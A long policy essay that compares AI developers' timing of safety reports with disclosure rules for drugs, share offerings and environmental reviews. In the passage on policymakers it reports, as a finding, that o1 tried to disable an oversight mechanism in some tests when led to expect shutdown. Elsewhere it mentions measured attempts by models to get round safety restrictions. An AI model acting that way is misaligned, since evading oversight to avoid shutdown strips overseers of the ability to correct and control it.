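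Suppose a developer publishes its hacking results and says nothing about biology. If it publishes late, having said nothing earlier, readers can rule out that it had mediocre biology results from the start. It would have published those early, though it wouldn't publish them now. That makes it more likely that the developer has no biology results at all, which is less alarming than having bad ones. The effect disappears if readers know when the developer finished each test, which is another reason to publish those dates.

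#### What silence meant in 2025

In Dye's terms, Google gave up its best excuse in April 2025 by saying it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. If readers believed that, the remaining innocent explanation was that publishing was burdensome, and a six-page card doesn't look burdensome enough to explain a three-week wait. Kevin Bankston's two suggestions, unfinished tests and a policy of withholding results, fit the two theories.

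xAI's silence about Grok 4 was harder to interpret because nobody outside knew whether the company had run any tests. When Dan Hendrycks said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, he made one worry less likely and another more likely. xAI probably had results, but it was choosing not to publish them.

A deadline makes a missing report easier to interpret. Without a deadline, a developer can say for weeks that it is still editing. When every developer has to publish by release day, a missing report means that the developer has either broken the rule or believes the rule doesn't apply to it, and outsiders can ask which on the first day. Common practice has some of the same effect, because a missing report stands out when rivals publish theirs on time.

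#### Who pays when silence hides a danger?

Bertomeu and colleagues show that, contrary to a common belief, companies don't always stay silent when disclosure is costly. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, silence alarms buyers so much that even companies with bad news would rather pay to publish. Frontier AI might seem to be such a case, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic.

But this works only if buyers pay less for a product when they suspect the worst. A company that buys a model capable of helping with a biological weapon may lose nothing, as long as the model does the company's work. The danger falls mostly on other people, and Bommasani and colleagues note that individuals can't meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society. Buyers are therefore more likely to punish silence about faults that harm them, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, than silence about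 weapons. Outsiders also find the weapons results hardest to verify.

Bommasani and colleagues also give a historical example of how long a company's silence can last when the public doesn't know about its research. They report that ExxonMobil researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company's public statements called such projections uncertain. ExxonMobil went further than silence by contradicting its own findings, but people could hardly demand the results of research they didn't know existed.

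### Does anybody use these reports?

A sceptic can accept this theory and still doubt that the publication date matters. Few people read a long system card, and in the United States no reader can use one to block a launch. On this view, a report changes such a small share of decisions that delaying it does almost no harm.

Chae and colleagues have some evidence that few users choose models by their safety documentation. They examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters had sections on safety. If many users chose models by this documentation, the better-documented models would probably be more popular. But the number of downloads was almost unrelated to how much the cards covered safety and governance, explaining less than 1% of the variation in coverage. The developer's identity explained much more.

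This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Chae and colleagues counted keywords, and a long section of general disclaimers scores well on that measure without helping anyone choose a model. They found many disclaimers warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it. Users may have ignored the cards because there was little in them worth reading. People who download free models may also behave differently from a hospital or a bank that pays for a frontier model. And someone who chose a model on price can still use its report to decide on safeguards, which wouldn't change the number of downloads.

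Journalists and watchdog groups read the reports quickly. Kahn and Nolan published their article on the Gemini 2.5 Pro card one day after it appeared, and included Bankston's criticism of what the card left out. They also compared the card with Meta's for Llama 4, which was about as short and had also drawn criticism from safety experts. If OpenAI had published its GPT-5.3-Codex card late, the Midas Project's complaint about that model would probably have come later too, after more customers had adopted it. Many people who will never open a system card learn about its contents from these few readers.

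Policymakers use the reports too, though more slowly. In a report requested by Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for o1. In one test, o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when testers led it to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal. Bommasani and colleagues use this result, along with similar findings from other models, to argue that oversight should cover what happens inside AI companies as well as the products they sell. Their final version came out in June 2025, about six months after o1's release, so they could still have used the card if OpenAI had published it three weeks late.

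Bommasani and colleagues write that governments need information about a model to exercise due diligence when they buy AI, either directly or as part of another product. That is a good reason for an agency to ask for a safety report, but it doesn't show how often a report changes what the agency buys. If an agency made a published report a condition of purchase, the developer would also have a reason to publish on time, because each day of delay would postpone a sale.

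## What does drug approval show about disclosure before sale?

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved the drug. AI models don't need such approval, even in the EU, where a regulator should get a confidential report by release day. Drug companies must also submit some evidence after sales begin, and they often submit it late. Their record therefore helps show how much it matters whether a deadline falls before or after release.

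### What the FDA sees and what the public sees

A company spends years testing a drug on people in clinical trials, then applies to the FDA for permission to sell it. The FDA relies on the company's tests rather than running its own. Its staff study the full trial reports and weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency doctors.

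By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law forces the agency to meet these targets. If it finds the evidence inadequate, it sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it can't approve the drug in its current form. Some companies fix the problem and win approval later. American Action Forum, a think tank, counted 157 of these letters for novel drugs over the past decade. The FDA approved about 56 novel drugs a year in the same period, or roughly 3.6 for every letter.

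The FDA approves a drug and its label together, and sales can begin only after that. The label is the official text for doctors on what the drug treats, how to prescribe it and what harm it can do.

The public sees much less of this process, and sees it later. FDA rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*.

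| Stage | What the FDA has | What the public usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The company's full trial reports | Whatever the company announces |
| Refusal | Its own letter giving the reasons | The company's account and, since September 2025, some of the letters |
| Approval | The trial reports and the agreed label | The label, then the FDA's review documents |
| After sales begin | New trial results and reports of side effects | Any results the company posts, and new warnings |

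Doctors therefore have the main safety information before they write the first prescription, but outsiders usually can't check the FDA's reasoning until it has decided. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, recommended 32 changes to make the agency more open, including 17 left over from an earlier list of 18.

### Why the FDA began publishing its refusals

For years, drug companies could largely decide how to explain to the public why the FDA had refused to approve a drug. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. *An Incomplete Response*, in Life Science Leader, reports that the press releases covered 93 of the 687 reasons given in the letters, about 14%. AI developers have similar freedom when no rule sets the contents of a safety report, as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

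The FDA published more than 200 complete response letters in July 2025. All of them concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already public, as Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The larger change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets and personal information removed.

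Some companies became more open about FDA rejections. Disc, a biotechnology company, published the FDA's rejection letter when it announced the decision in February 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. In BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*, the analyst Ritu Baral recalled a company that had told investors the FDA's reasons were unclear. Once the letters were public, she saw that the agency had been clear and consistent.

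But the policy has been unstable. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA, arguing that the letters revealed confidential information and that companies should have more say before publication. The agency paused publication that month. It confirmed the pause in July and released 14 more letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have stopped publishing letters again by 12 November.

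Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said he decided against publishing the letters because redacting them would take too many staff, not because companies objected. The same problem could arise if AI developers had to publish the confidential reports they write for the EU. The work of redaction is a weaker excuse for delaying a system card, which the developer writes for the public from the start.

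### When sales come before the evidence

For serious illnesses, the FDA can grant *accelerated approval* based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as whether a tumour shrinks. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw its approval or the company can take the drug off the market (AJMC, 2025).

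This is the closest parallel in drug regulation to releasing an AI model and promising the safety report later, although with the drug, the testing is late as well as the publication.

The FDA's disputed approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 led the health department's inspector general to examine the accelerated approval system in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Of 278 accelerated approvals, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, according to MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial*. Many of those drugs were new to the market, so an unfinished trial wasn't necessarily late. BioPharma Dive reported that 35 of the 104 were past their planned completion date, or 13% of all accelerated approvals. *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* (Craven,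 2022) notes that four were more than five years late.

The trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, finished in 2019, 64 months overdue, and didn't confirm the benefit. In the autumn of 2022 the FDA was still preparing a meeting about whether to withdraw the drug. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials, according to MedCity News.

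A later study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that companies did not complete most confirmatory trials by the agreed time. HCPLive quotes the study's conclusion that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays". Once a drug is on sale, the company has less to gain from finishing the trial and may lose the product if the result is bad.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also clarified how the FDA withdraws an approval. *FDA and industry support fixes to accelerated approval program* (Eglovitch, 2023) suggests that companies didn't fight the change. The reform moves part of the obligation to before approval, when the company still needs the FDA's permission and so has a strong reason to comply.

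### The one-year deadline for trial results

A 2007 law requires companies, universities and other sponsors to post the results of certain trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of the *primary completion date*. This is the date when researchers collect the last data for the trial's main outcome. Disputes over which trials the law covered lasted until the government issued detailed rules, which took effect in 2017. Those rules allow fines of more than $10,000 a day.

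In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked whether sponsors had reported results as the law required. They downloaded the whole registry, more than 316,000 trials, and used its data to identify the 4,209 whose results were due by 16 September 2019. They excluded 666 trials with official permission to report late, along with trials whose status was unclear.

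| Outcome by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor submitted results on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Sponsor submitted results late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Sponsor hadn't submitted results | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline. Some trials in the last row were only recently overdue, so their sponsors may have submitted results later. Still, the share submitted on time stopped improving in July 2018.

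Submissions rose sharply as the due date approached, which suggests that sponsors responded to the deadline. After adjustment for differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. But companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave an overdue trial unreported. The US government had the worst record, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time.

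DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors ignored the law, despite possible fines of $10,000 a day, because regulators apparently took no enforcement action. At that rate, the possible fine for one trial reaches $1 million after 100 days, which equals California's maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. No fines are known to have been issued under SB 53 either.

A weak legal duty to report results may still be better than none. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that almost 90% of the trials it examined had no results in the American registry in October 2020, and American law required results for only four of those. The comparison is rough, because universities report less often than companies even when American law requires results.

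*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, from December 2025, also found large gaps. Of 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017, only 46% had summary results in the registry. But researchers had published results somewhere, including in journals, for 58% of the trials within two years and 81% within five. These figures include trials that weren't legally required to report results, so they don't measure compliance. They do show that many results that are late to the registry or missing from it eventually come out elsewhere.

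### Do review deadlines make drugs less safe?

Deadlines can also pressure the people checking the evidence. The FDA accepted target dates for its decisions under a system in which drug companies pay fees towards reviews. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which clearly helped patients waiting for useful drugs.

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that suggested the FDA's approval deadlines had a drawback. Drugs the agency had approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it had approved at other times.

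The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its senior drug officials, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study compared ordinary approvals with a small and perhaps unusual group approved earlier or later.

That July, Carpenter acknowledged errors the FDA had found, but said the FDA's own records also contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. Carpenter maintained that this was higher than the rate for other drugs. But 15% of 88 is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

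In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a new dataset and again linked deadlines to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*.

Both sides agree that many decisions come shortly before deadlines, but it is much less certain whether the rush causes harm. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs might cause more problems later even if nobody hurried. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally difficult applications, which is hard to do from approval dates.

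Because no regulator reviews the AI model, the developer's own testers face the deadline pressure. But unlike the FDA's reviewers, the developer sets its own launch date and can postpone it.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

A deadline before sale is much stronger when someone can refuse permission to sell. A drug company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so it can't put off finishing its application until after launch. California's rule for AI also sets a deadline before release, but nothing physically or legally stops the launch if the report is missing, as the release of Grok 4.5 showed.

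Copying the FDA's timetable would be impractical, however. Standard reviews take 10 to 12 months, while a leading AI model stays ahead for about seven weeks. Even the FDA's fastest scheme, a pilot launched in 2025, aimed to review drugs in one to two months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. The FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs in the scheme by November 2026, when it reportedly shelved the scheme. But BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* quotes the agency as saying that work on it was "ongoing".

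Drugs and AI also differ in the evidence available to regulators. Researchers specify a drug trial's main outcome, such as survival, in the registry, and regulators know how to interpret it. In February 2026 the FDA began to accept one well-controlled trial as the default basis for approval, where it had usually expected more than one, according to BioSpace's *FDA Policy Tracker 2026* (2026). AI has no agreed trial of this kind, and developers choose most of their own tests and thresholds. A regulator with the power to refuse a model would first have to decide what result justified a refusal.

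Drug approval requires years of trials and still misses some dangers. About a third of the novel drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new warning on the label, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. Some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug for a long time. AI developers have even less time to find rare faults before launch, so a complete report on release day would still need updates.

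The 2022 reform is the part of drug law that would transfer most easily to AI, because it doesn't require every test to be finished before sale. A developer that launches with unfinished tests could name them in its release-day report, show that they had already started, and give a date for the results. No regulator could enforce those dates as the FDA can, because there would be no approval to withhold, but outsiders would at least know when the developer had missed one.

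## What do securities offerings show about disclosure at the moment of sale?

American securities law sets out what a company must disclose before it offers shares to the public and what must happen before it can sell them. Unlike the FDA, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't judge the quality of the product. A company with poor prospects can sell shares if it describes its business honestly. SB 53 similarly requires disclosure rather than approval for AI models.

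### The three stages of an offering

The Securities Act of 1933 divides a public offering into three stages. A company can't offer its shares before it files a registration statement, a document describing its business, finances and risks. Open Casebook's *Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933* (2024) explains that "offer" covers anything that "conditions the market", so even general publicity can break the rule. After filing, the company can make offers and hand out a preliminary prospectus, the part of the registration statement meant for investors, but it can't sell shares until the registration statement takes effect.

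By default, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing, and an amendment restarts the count, according to *registration of public offerings* (2019), a set of study notes. In practice, most companies add a clause that keeps the filing from taking effect automatically. SEC staff read the document and send comments, the company amends it in reply, and the SEC then declares it effective on an agreed day.

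A company can submit a confidential draft of its registration statement and get the SEC staff's first comments in private. The staff extended this option to more kinds of filing in March 2025. But International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* explains that the company must make the registration statement public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which executives pitch the shares to investors.

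Anthropic went through these stages in autumn 2026. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing and warned that nobody could buy the shares until the registration took effect. Fifteen days later, on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) gave notice of its roadshow and proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and that day Anthropic (2026) set the final terms at 980 million shares for $83 each, or about $81 billion in total.

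| Stage | What the company can do | Anthropic's offering |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Prepare the documents, but make no offers to the public | Until 26 October |
| Waiting period | Make offers, but no sales | 26 October to 18 November |
| After the registration takes effect | Sell | From 18 November |

Investors had 23 days to read about Anthropic before any of them could buy in the offering, whereas Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after users got access to the model.

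The document Anthropic published in October left the price and number of shares blank, and both changed again in the last eight days. Securities law allows this because the company fills in the blanks before investors commit. An AI developer could similarly publish a draft safety report with empty rows for the final tests, which would answer Google's argument that a full report has to wait for the finished model. But a missing test is harder to notice than a missing price, because a reader of a system card may not know which tests it should include.

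Improper publicity during the waiting period can delay an offering for a "cooling off period", according to *Filing Requirements*, a chapter of a legal handbook. *The Registration Spine and the Three Periods*, an exam guide from CertFuel, notes that buyers may also be able to cancel their purchases if a company doesn't follow the required order, but SB 53 gives customers no such right.

### What did the buyer know at the time of sale?

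In a typical offering, investors agree to buy on the evening the company sets the price and receive the final prospectus afterwards. This raises the question of whether a seller can leave something important out of the pitch and disclose it only in the final prospectus.

SEC Rule 159 applies to lawsuits under section 12(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which lets buyers demand their money back if a prospectus or an oral statement was materially false or misleading. Under the rule, anything that buyers learn only after the sale "will not be taken into account", as set out in CustomsMobile's *Information available to purchaser at time of contract of sale*.

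Suppose a software company sells shares on Monday without telling investors that its largest customer has just cancelled its contract. On Wednesday it sends them the final prospectus, which mentions the cancellation. If a buyer sues, under a federal rule the court considers only what the company had told investors by Monday. Reading the prospectus on Wednesday doesn't defeat the buyer's claim, because the court also considers only what the buyer knew at the time of sale, as FindLaw's *Information available to purchaser at time of contract of sale* shows. To repair the mistake, the company has to tell buyers the truth and give them a real chance to cancel. The rule was still in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) in August 2026.

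A safety report published three weeks after a model's release, like Wednesday's prospectus, comes too late to inform people who have already bought. Someone who paid $200 for OpenAI's deep research on 2 February 2025 could rely only on the launch post. Under a rule like this one, OpenAI couldn't have defended itself against that subscriber by citing the prompt-injection results it published on 25 February.

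The subscriber might still have lost, because Section 12(a)(2) covers only false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. Google's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was its most capable model, for example, doesn't become misleading just because Google left out its weapons tests. This limit matters less in a share offering, because SEC forms list what the company has to disclose. A version of Rule 159 for AI would therefore be of little use without a similar list.

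AI customers also differ from shareholders in that they buy repeatedly. A person who subscribed to deep research on 2 February could read the system card before paying for a second month, and a business that pays for each request can decide every day whether to continue. A report published after release can therefore still inform later purchases, though it can't undo any harm from the first weeks.

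### How shelf registration lets companies sell quickly

A three-week public wait is tolerable for a company that goes public once, but it would be a heavy burden for a developer that releases a model every few weeks. Established companies that often sell shares or bonds would face the same problem if the SEC made them repeat the full process for each offering.

Some companies sell securities through *shelf registration*, which the SEC adopted in November 1983, according to the notes to an SEC statement posted on Mondo Visione. A company registers its securities once, on Form S-3, and then sells some of them whenever it likes over the next few years. The registration statement refers to the company's regular financial reports, so it stays up to date as the company files new ones. For each sale, the company adds only a short supplement with the terms and anything new.

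Under the current rules, as described in National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform*, a company can sell this quickly only if it has reported to the SEC for 12 months and files its reports on time. It can sell as much as it wants if outside investors hold at least $75 million of its shares. Otherwise, it can sell only up to a third of the value of those investors' shares in any 12 months.

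The largest companies get automatic shelf registration, which takes effect as soon as they file. Mondaq's *SEC proposes sweeping registered offering reform and filer status simplification* puts the threshold at $700 million in shares held by outside investors or $1 billion in registered debt.

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed dropping the 12-month wait and the $75 million minimum for shelf registration. A company could then use it straight after going public, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026) points out. White & Case's *SEC's Registered Offering Reform Proposal* (2026) explains the theory that timely, current reporting protects investors better than a company's size or the length of its record does. The SEC estimated that over 60% more companies would qualify. It hadn't adopted the change by late November, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s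 Public Company Agenda* (2026) forecast final rules on the agency's main projects in early 2027.

### Would a shelf suit developers that release every few weeks?

A shelf system would formalise the kind of reuse SpaceXAI practised when it carried wording from its Grok 4.5 card into its Grok 4.6 card. The developer of Heron, the invented model from the opening section, might publish a standing document every January and July covering its thresholds, test methods, usual safeguards and how it decides whether to launch. The developer would then need to publish only a supplement of a few pages when Heron's public preview opened on 24 March. The supplement would give the version tested, the changes since the last model, each dangerous-capability result beside its threshold, any unfinished tests and the company's reasons for going ahead.

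Part of this system already exists. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and OpenAI covered two more models by adding an appendix to its GPT-6 Astra card. A short supplement would be easier to finish by release day than a full system card, so a developer would have less reason to publish late.

The main danger is that a developer would carry over too much from an earlier model's report. Shares that a company sells in June carry the same rights as those it sold in March, but a model released in June may be able to do things that the March model couldn't. A developer should therefore reuse an earlier model's test results in the supplement only if it explains why they still apply. A model that reaches a higher risk threshold, as Astra did for hacking, should get a full report. Securities law similarly requires a company to amend the registration statement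 itself when its situation changes fundamentally.

The standing document would also have to be recent. The SEC proposed wider access to shelf registration in the same month that it proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones, according to A&O Shearman. If it adopts both changes, more companies will be able to sell securities quickly using older accounts, although they must still disclose major events in between. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and Astra within seven months in 2026, and a standing document written before the first of them might have described the risks of the last one badly.

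Shelf registration's penalty for lateness would be worth copying. A company that files a regular report late can lose the use of Form S-3. The SEC has proposed to forgive one late report every 12 months if the company files it within seven days of the deadline, National Law Review reports. If the same rule applied to safety reports, SpaceXAI's six-day delay with Grok 4.5 would have qualified for forgiveness, while OpenAI, Google and xAI would have lost the right to publish short supplements because of their delays of 22 to 42 days in 2025.

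Losing a faster route to release may worry a developer more than a fine of $1 million. But the threat depends on a body with the authority to require the slower route, and American AI law has no such body. If a developer that lost the faster route could still release its model on the day it chose, its punishment would mostly be having to write a longer document.

### Does mandatory disclosure help investors?

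The best-known evidence comes from a 1964 change in the law. Companies listed on an exchange had been required to publish regular financial information since 1934. The 1964 amendments extended this duty to the larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers and outside the exchanges. Economists could then compare the two groups.

*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares the most affected over-the-counter companies with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation. In the weeks around the announcement that an affected company had begun to comply, its shares earned about 3.5% more than expected. From the proposal of the law until it took force, the affected companies' shares outperformed those of the listed companies by between 11.5% and 22.1%. Investors seem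 to have valued the new information, or the discipline it imposed on managers.

The smaller figure is more convincing because it covers only a few weeks, which left less time for other events to move the shares. Greenstone and colleagues also couldn't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders, who had previously known more than everyone else. A gain at insiders' expense would still benefit outside shareholders, but it might not benefit the economy as a whole.

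Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, disputed the result. They found that most of the over-the-counter companies in earlier studies were already giving investors financial information before the law required it. They also studied companies that moved to the New York Stock Exchange, which brought a new duty to disclose before 1964 but often didn't afterwards. If investors valued that duty, news of a move should have raised share prices more before the law than after it. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that investors hadn't valued the mandated disclosures.

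Their test is indirect, because moving to the exchange also makes shares easier to trade, and that effect could hide a modest gain from disclosure. But their first finding casts serious doubt on the larger estimates. If most companies were already disclosing, it is hard to see why a law requiring it would make their shares worth a fifth more.

The same pattern may hold for AI. OpenAI and Google were already publishing reports for their flagship models on release day before SB 53 took effect, so a study of the average developer might find that the law changed little. Any benefit would come from the companies that wouldn't have published without it.

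Neither study compares disclosure before a sale with disclosure after one. The 1964 law required regular reports about shares that people were already trading, which is closer to updating a system card than to publishing the first one. The studies are therefore evidence about whether compulsory disclosure is worth having, but they don't show how much investors gain from receiving it before the sale, as the 1933 Act requires.

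### Whose loss is it?

An investor who ignores a prospectus mostly risks their own money, but an AI model can harm people who never used it.

Anthropic's registration statement has about 94 pages of risk factors, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In one of them, the company warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large for it to insure. An investor who reads this can offer less for the shares or buy none, and one who buys can lose no more than the purchase price. A bystander injured in the incident has neither option, and a rule that refunded investors wouldn't help that person.

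A document written for investors also describes danger differently. Mowshowitz (2026), who read Anthropic's filing as closely as he usually reads a model card, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He is one critic, and a prospectus is meant to cover threats to the business. But the filing warns that models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" without indicating how often they do. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gave outsiders a usable rate for one such behaviour, attempts to get round safety restrictions.

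Investors can use a prospectus because financial statements follow common accounting rules and independent auditors check them. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares had risen in value. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. Readers can separate these figures because every listed American company has to define them in much the same way.

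Safety reports have no such rules. SpaceXAI revised the hacking score it had printed for Claude Opus 4.8. The old score counted a refusal as zero, while the new one was measured without safeguards. Both were defensible, and no common standard specified which one to print.

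## What does environmental review show about reporting before a decision?

American environmental law sets an earlier deadline than securities law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must report on the damage a project may do before deciding whether to build, fund or approve it. Like SB 53, the act requires disclosure without forbidding a harmful choice.

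### From draft to decision

For a large project, such as a dam or a railway, the agency writes an *environmental impact statement* covering the likely harm, ways to reduce it, and alternatives to the project. It publishes a draft and asks other agencies, affected tribes and the public to comment, then responds to their criticisms in the final version. Under government-wide rules that lasted from 1978 until 2025, it then had to wait at least 30 days before announcing its decision.

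Most decisions don't require a full environmental impact statement. An agency that isn't sure whether a project will do significant harm first writes a shorter *environmental assessment*, and can stop there if it finds no significant impact. Many routine actions need neither document. These shorter routes account for about 99% of reviews, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process.

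The Supreme Court's decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows the act's limits most clearly. The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort on an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. Opponents objected that the Service had no complete plan to protect the local mule deer and the valley's air. The Court held unanimously that the Service had to discuss such protections but didn't have to adopt them, because NEPA prohibits "uninformed" decisions rather than "unwise" ones. Under NEPA, the Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd.

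A developer that publishes its report on release day under SB 53 has already decided to release the model, whereas an agency under NEPA should still be deciding when it publishes its review. The Supreme Court wanted agencies to find out about serious harm before resources had been committed or "the die otherwise cast".

Early publication also gives other people time to prepare. Much of the pollution at Sandy Butte would have come from wood fires in new buildings on private land, which the county regulated, so the county needed advance notice. If the report on a model that is unusually good at hacking comes out on release day, a bank's security team gets no such notice.

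The Court also considered what an agency should write when it doesn't know how bad the damage will be. An older rule had required a "worst case analysis". The Court accepted the rule that replaced it, which required a summary of the credible scientific evidence and an evaluation based on generally accepted methods. When an AI developer can't put an upper limit on a capability, as METR couldn't with o1-preview, it could publish the same kind of summary and evaluation without waiting for a firm answer.

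### A report that came after the promise

The Ninth Circuit case *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) is an example of a report that came too late. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, wanted to resume hunting after a seventy-year pause. They needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission and asked the federal government to request one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
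| 22 March 1996 | The federal oceans agency, NOAA, signs a contract promising to seek a quota |
| 22 August 1997 | NOAA circulates a draft environmental assessment |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a new, similar contract |
| 17 October 1997 | NOAA publishes the final assessment and finds no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The Commission's annual meeting opens, and it later approves a quota |

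NOAA finished the assessment before anyone could legally hunt under the quota, but the court ruled that the assessment came too late. The judges put the "point of commitment" at March 1996. After that, a finding of serious harm might have forced NOAA to break its contract, and the court thought it highly likely that this had slanted the assessment. It ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and start the review over. Under the ruling, agencies can still have a preferred plan before they finish a review, and the court noted that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the results.

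Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He agreed that an assessment must come before an irreversible commitment, but thought NOAA hadn't made such a commitment, because it still had to issue regulations before the first hunt and could have refused to issue them. He pointed out that the majority hadn't identified any error in the assessment itself. In his view, it made little sense to prepare a 200-page review before the Commission had made a hunt possible.

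*Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (Associated Press, 2002) reported that the second assessment was also rejected in court, partly because the government hadn't adequately determined the effect on local whales. The Ninth Circuit (2004) later held that the government should have prepared a full impact statement. These rulings suggest that the agency's work had gaps, though they don't prove that the early promise caused them.

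### What commits a developer to a launch?

In *Metcalf*, NOAA made its promise before studying the effects, which AI critics would call late testing rather than late publication. The equivalent question for AI is when a developer can no longer practically decide against release.

| Step | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| Paying for training | Keep the model private, although the money is gone |
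| Promising customers a date, without conditions | Cancel, but only by breaking the promise |
| Opening a preview on its own servers | End access, but not undo harm that has already happened |
| Publishing the model's weights | Almost nothing, because other people have copies |

Suppose that on 10 March the developer of Heron, the invented model from the opening section, signs a contract to supply it to a cloud company from 24 March. The safety tests should come before 10 March under the majority's reasoning, because a bad result after that would put the developer in breach. Kleinfeld's reasoning would allow testing to continue until the executives met on 20 March, since they could still refuse the launch. A clause making delivery depend on the test results would satisfy both views.

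Publishing the weights is the clearest irreversible step, so a developer that plans to do so has the best reason to report early. Opening a preview is harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit relied on an earlier case in which it had stopped the Forest Service from building a logging road before assessing the timber sales, because the agency would be much more likely to approve the sales once the road existed. A preview can similarly make general availability much harder to cancel once thousands of businesses have built software on it. A developer that waits until then to assess safety has already made release more likely.

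### What do full reviews cost?

Full reviews typically take years. The Council on Environmental Quality examined 1,903 impact statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. The median time from announcement to final statement was 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Even 2.2 years is about 16 times as long as a leading AI model typically stays ahead. The old 30-day wait alone would take up about 60% of that lead, which is a problem for anyone who proposes a similar comment period before AI releases.

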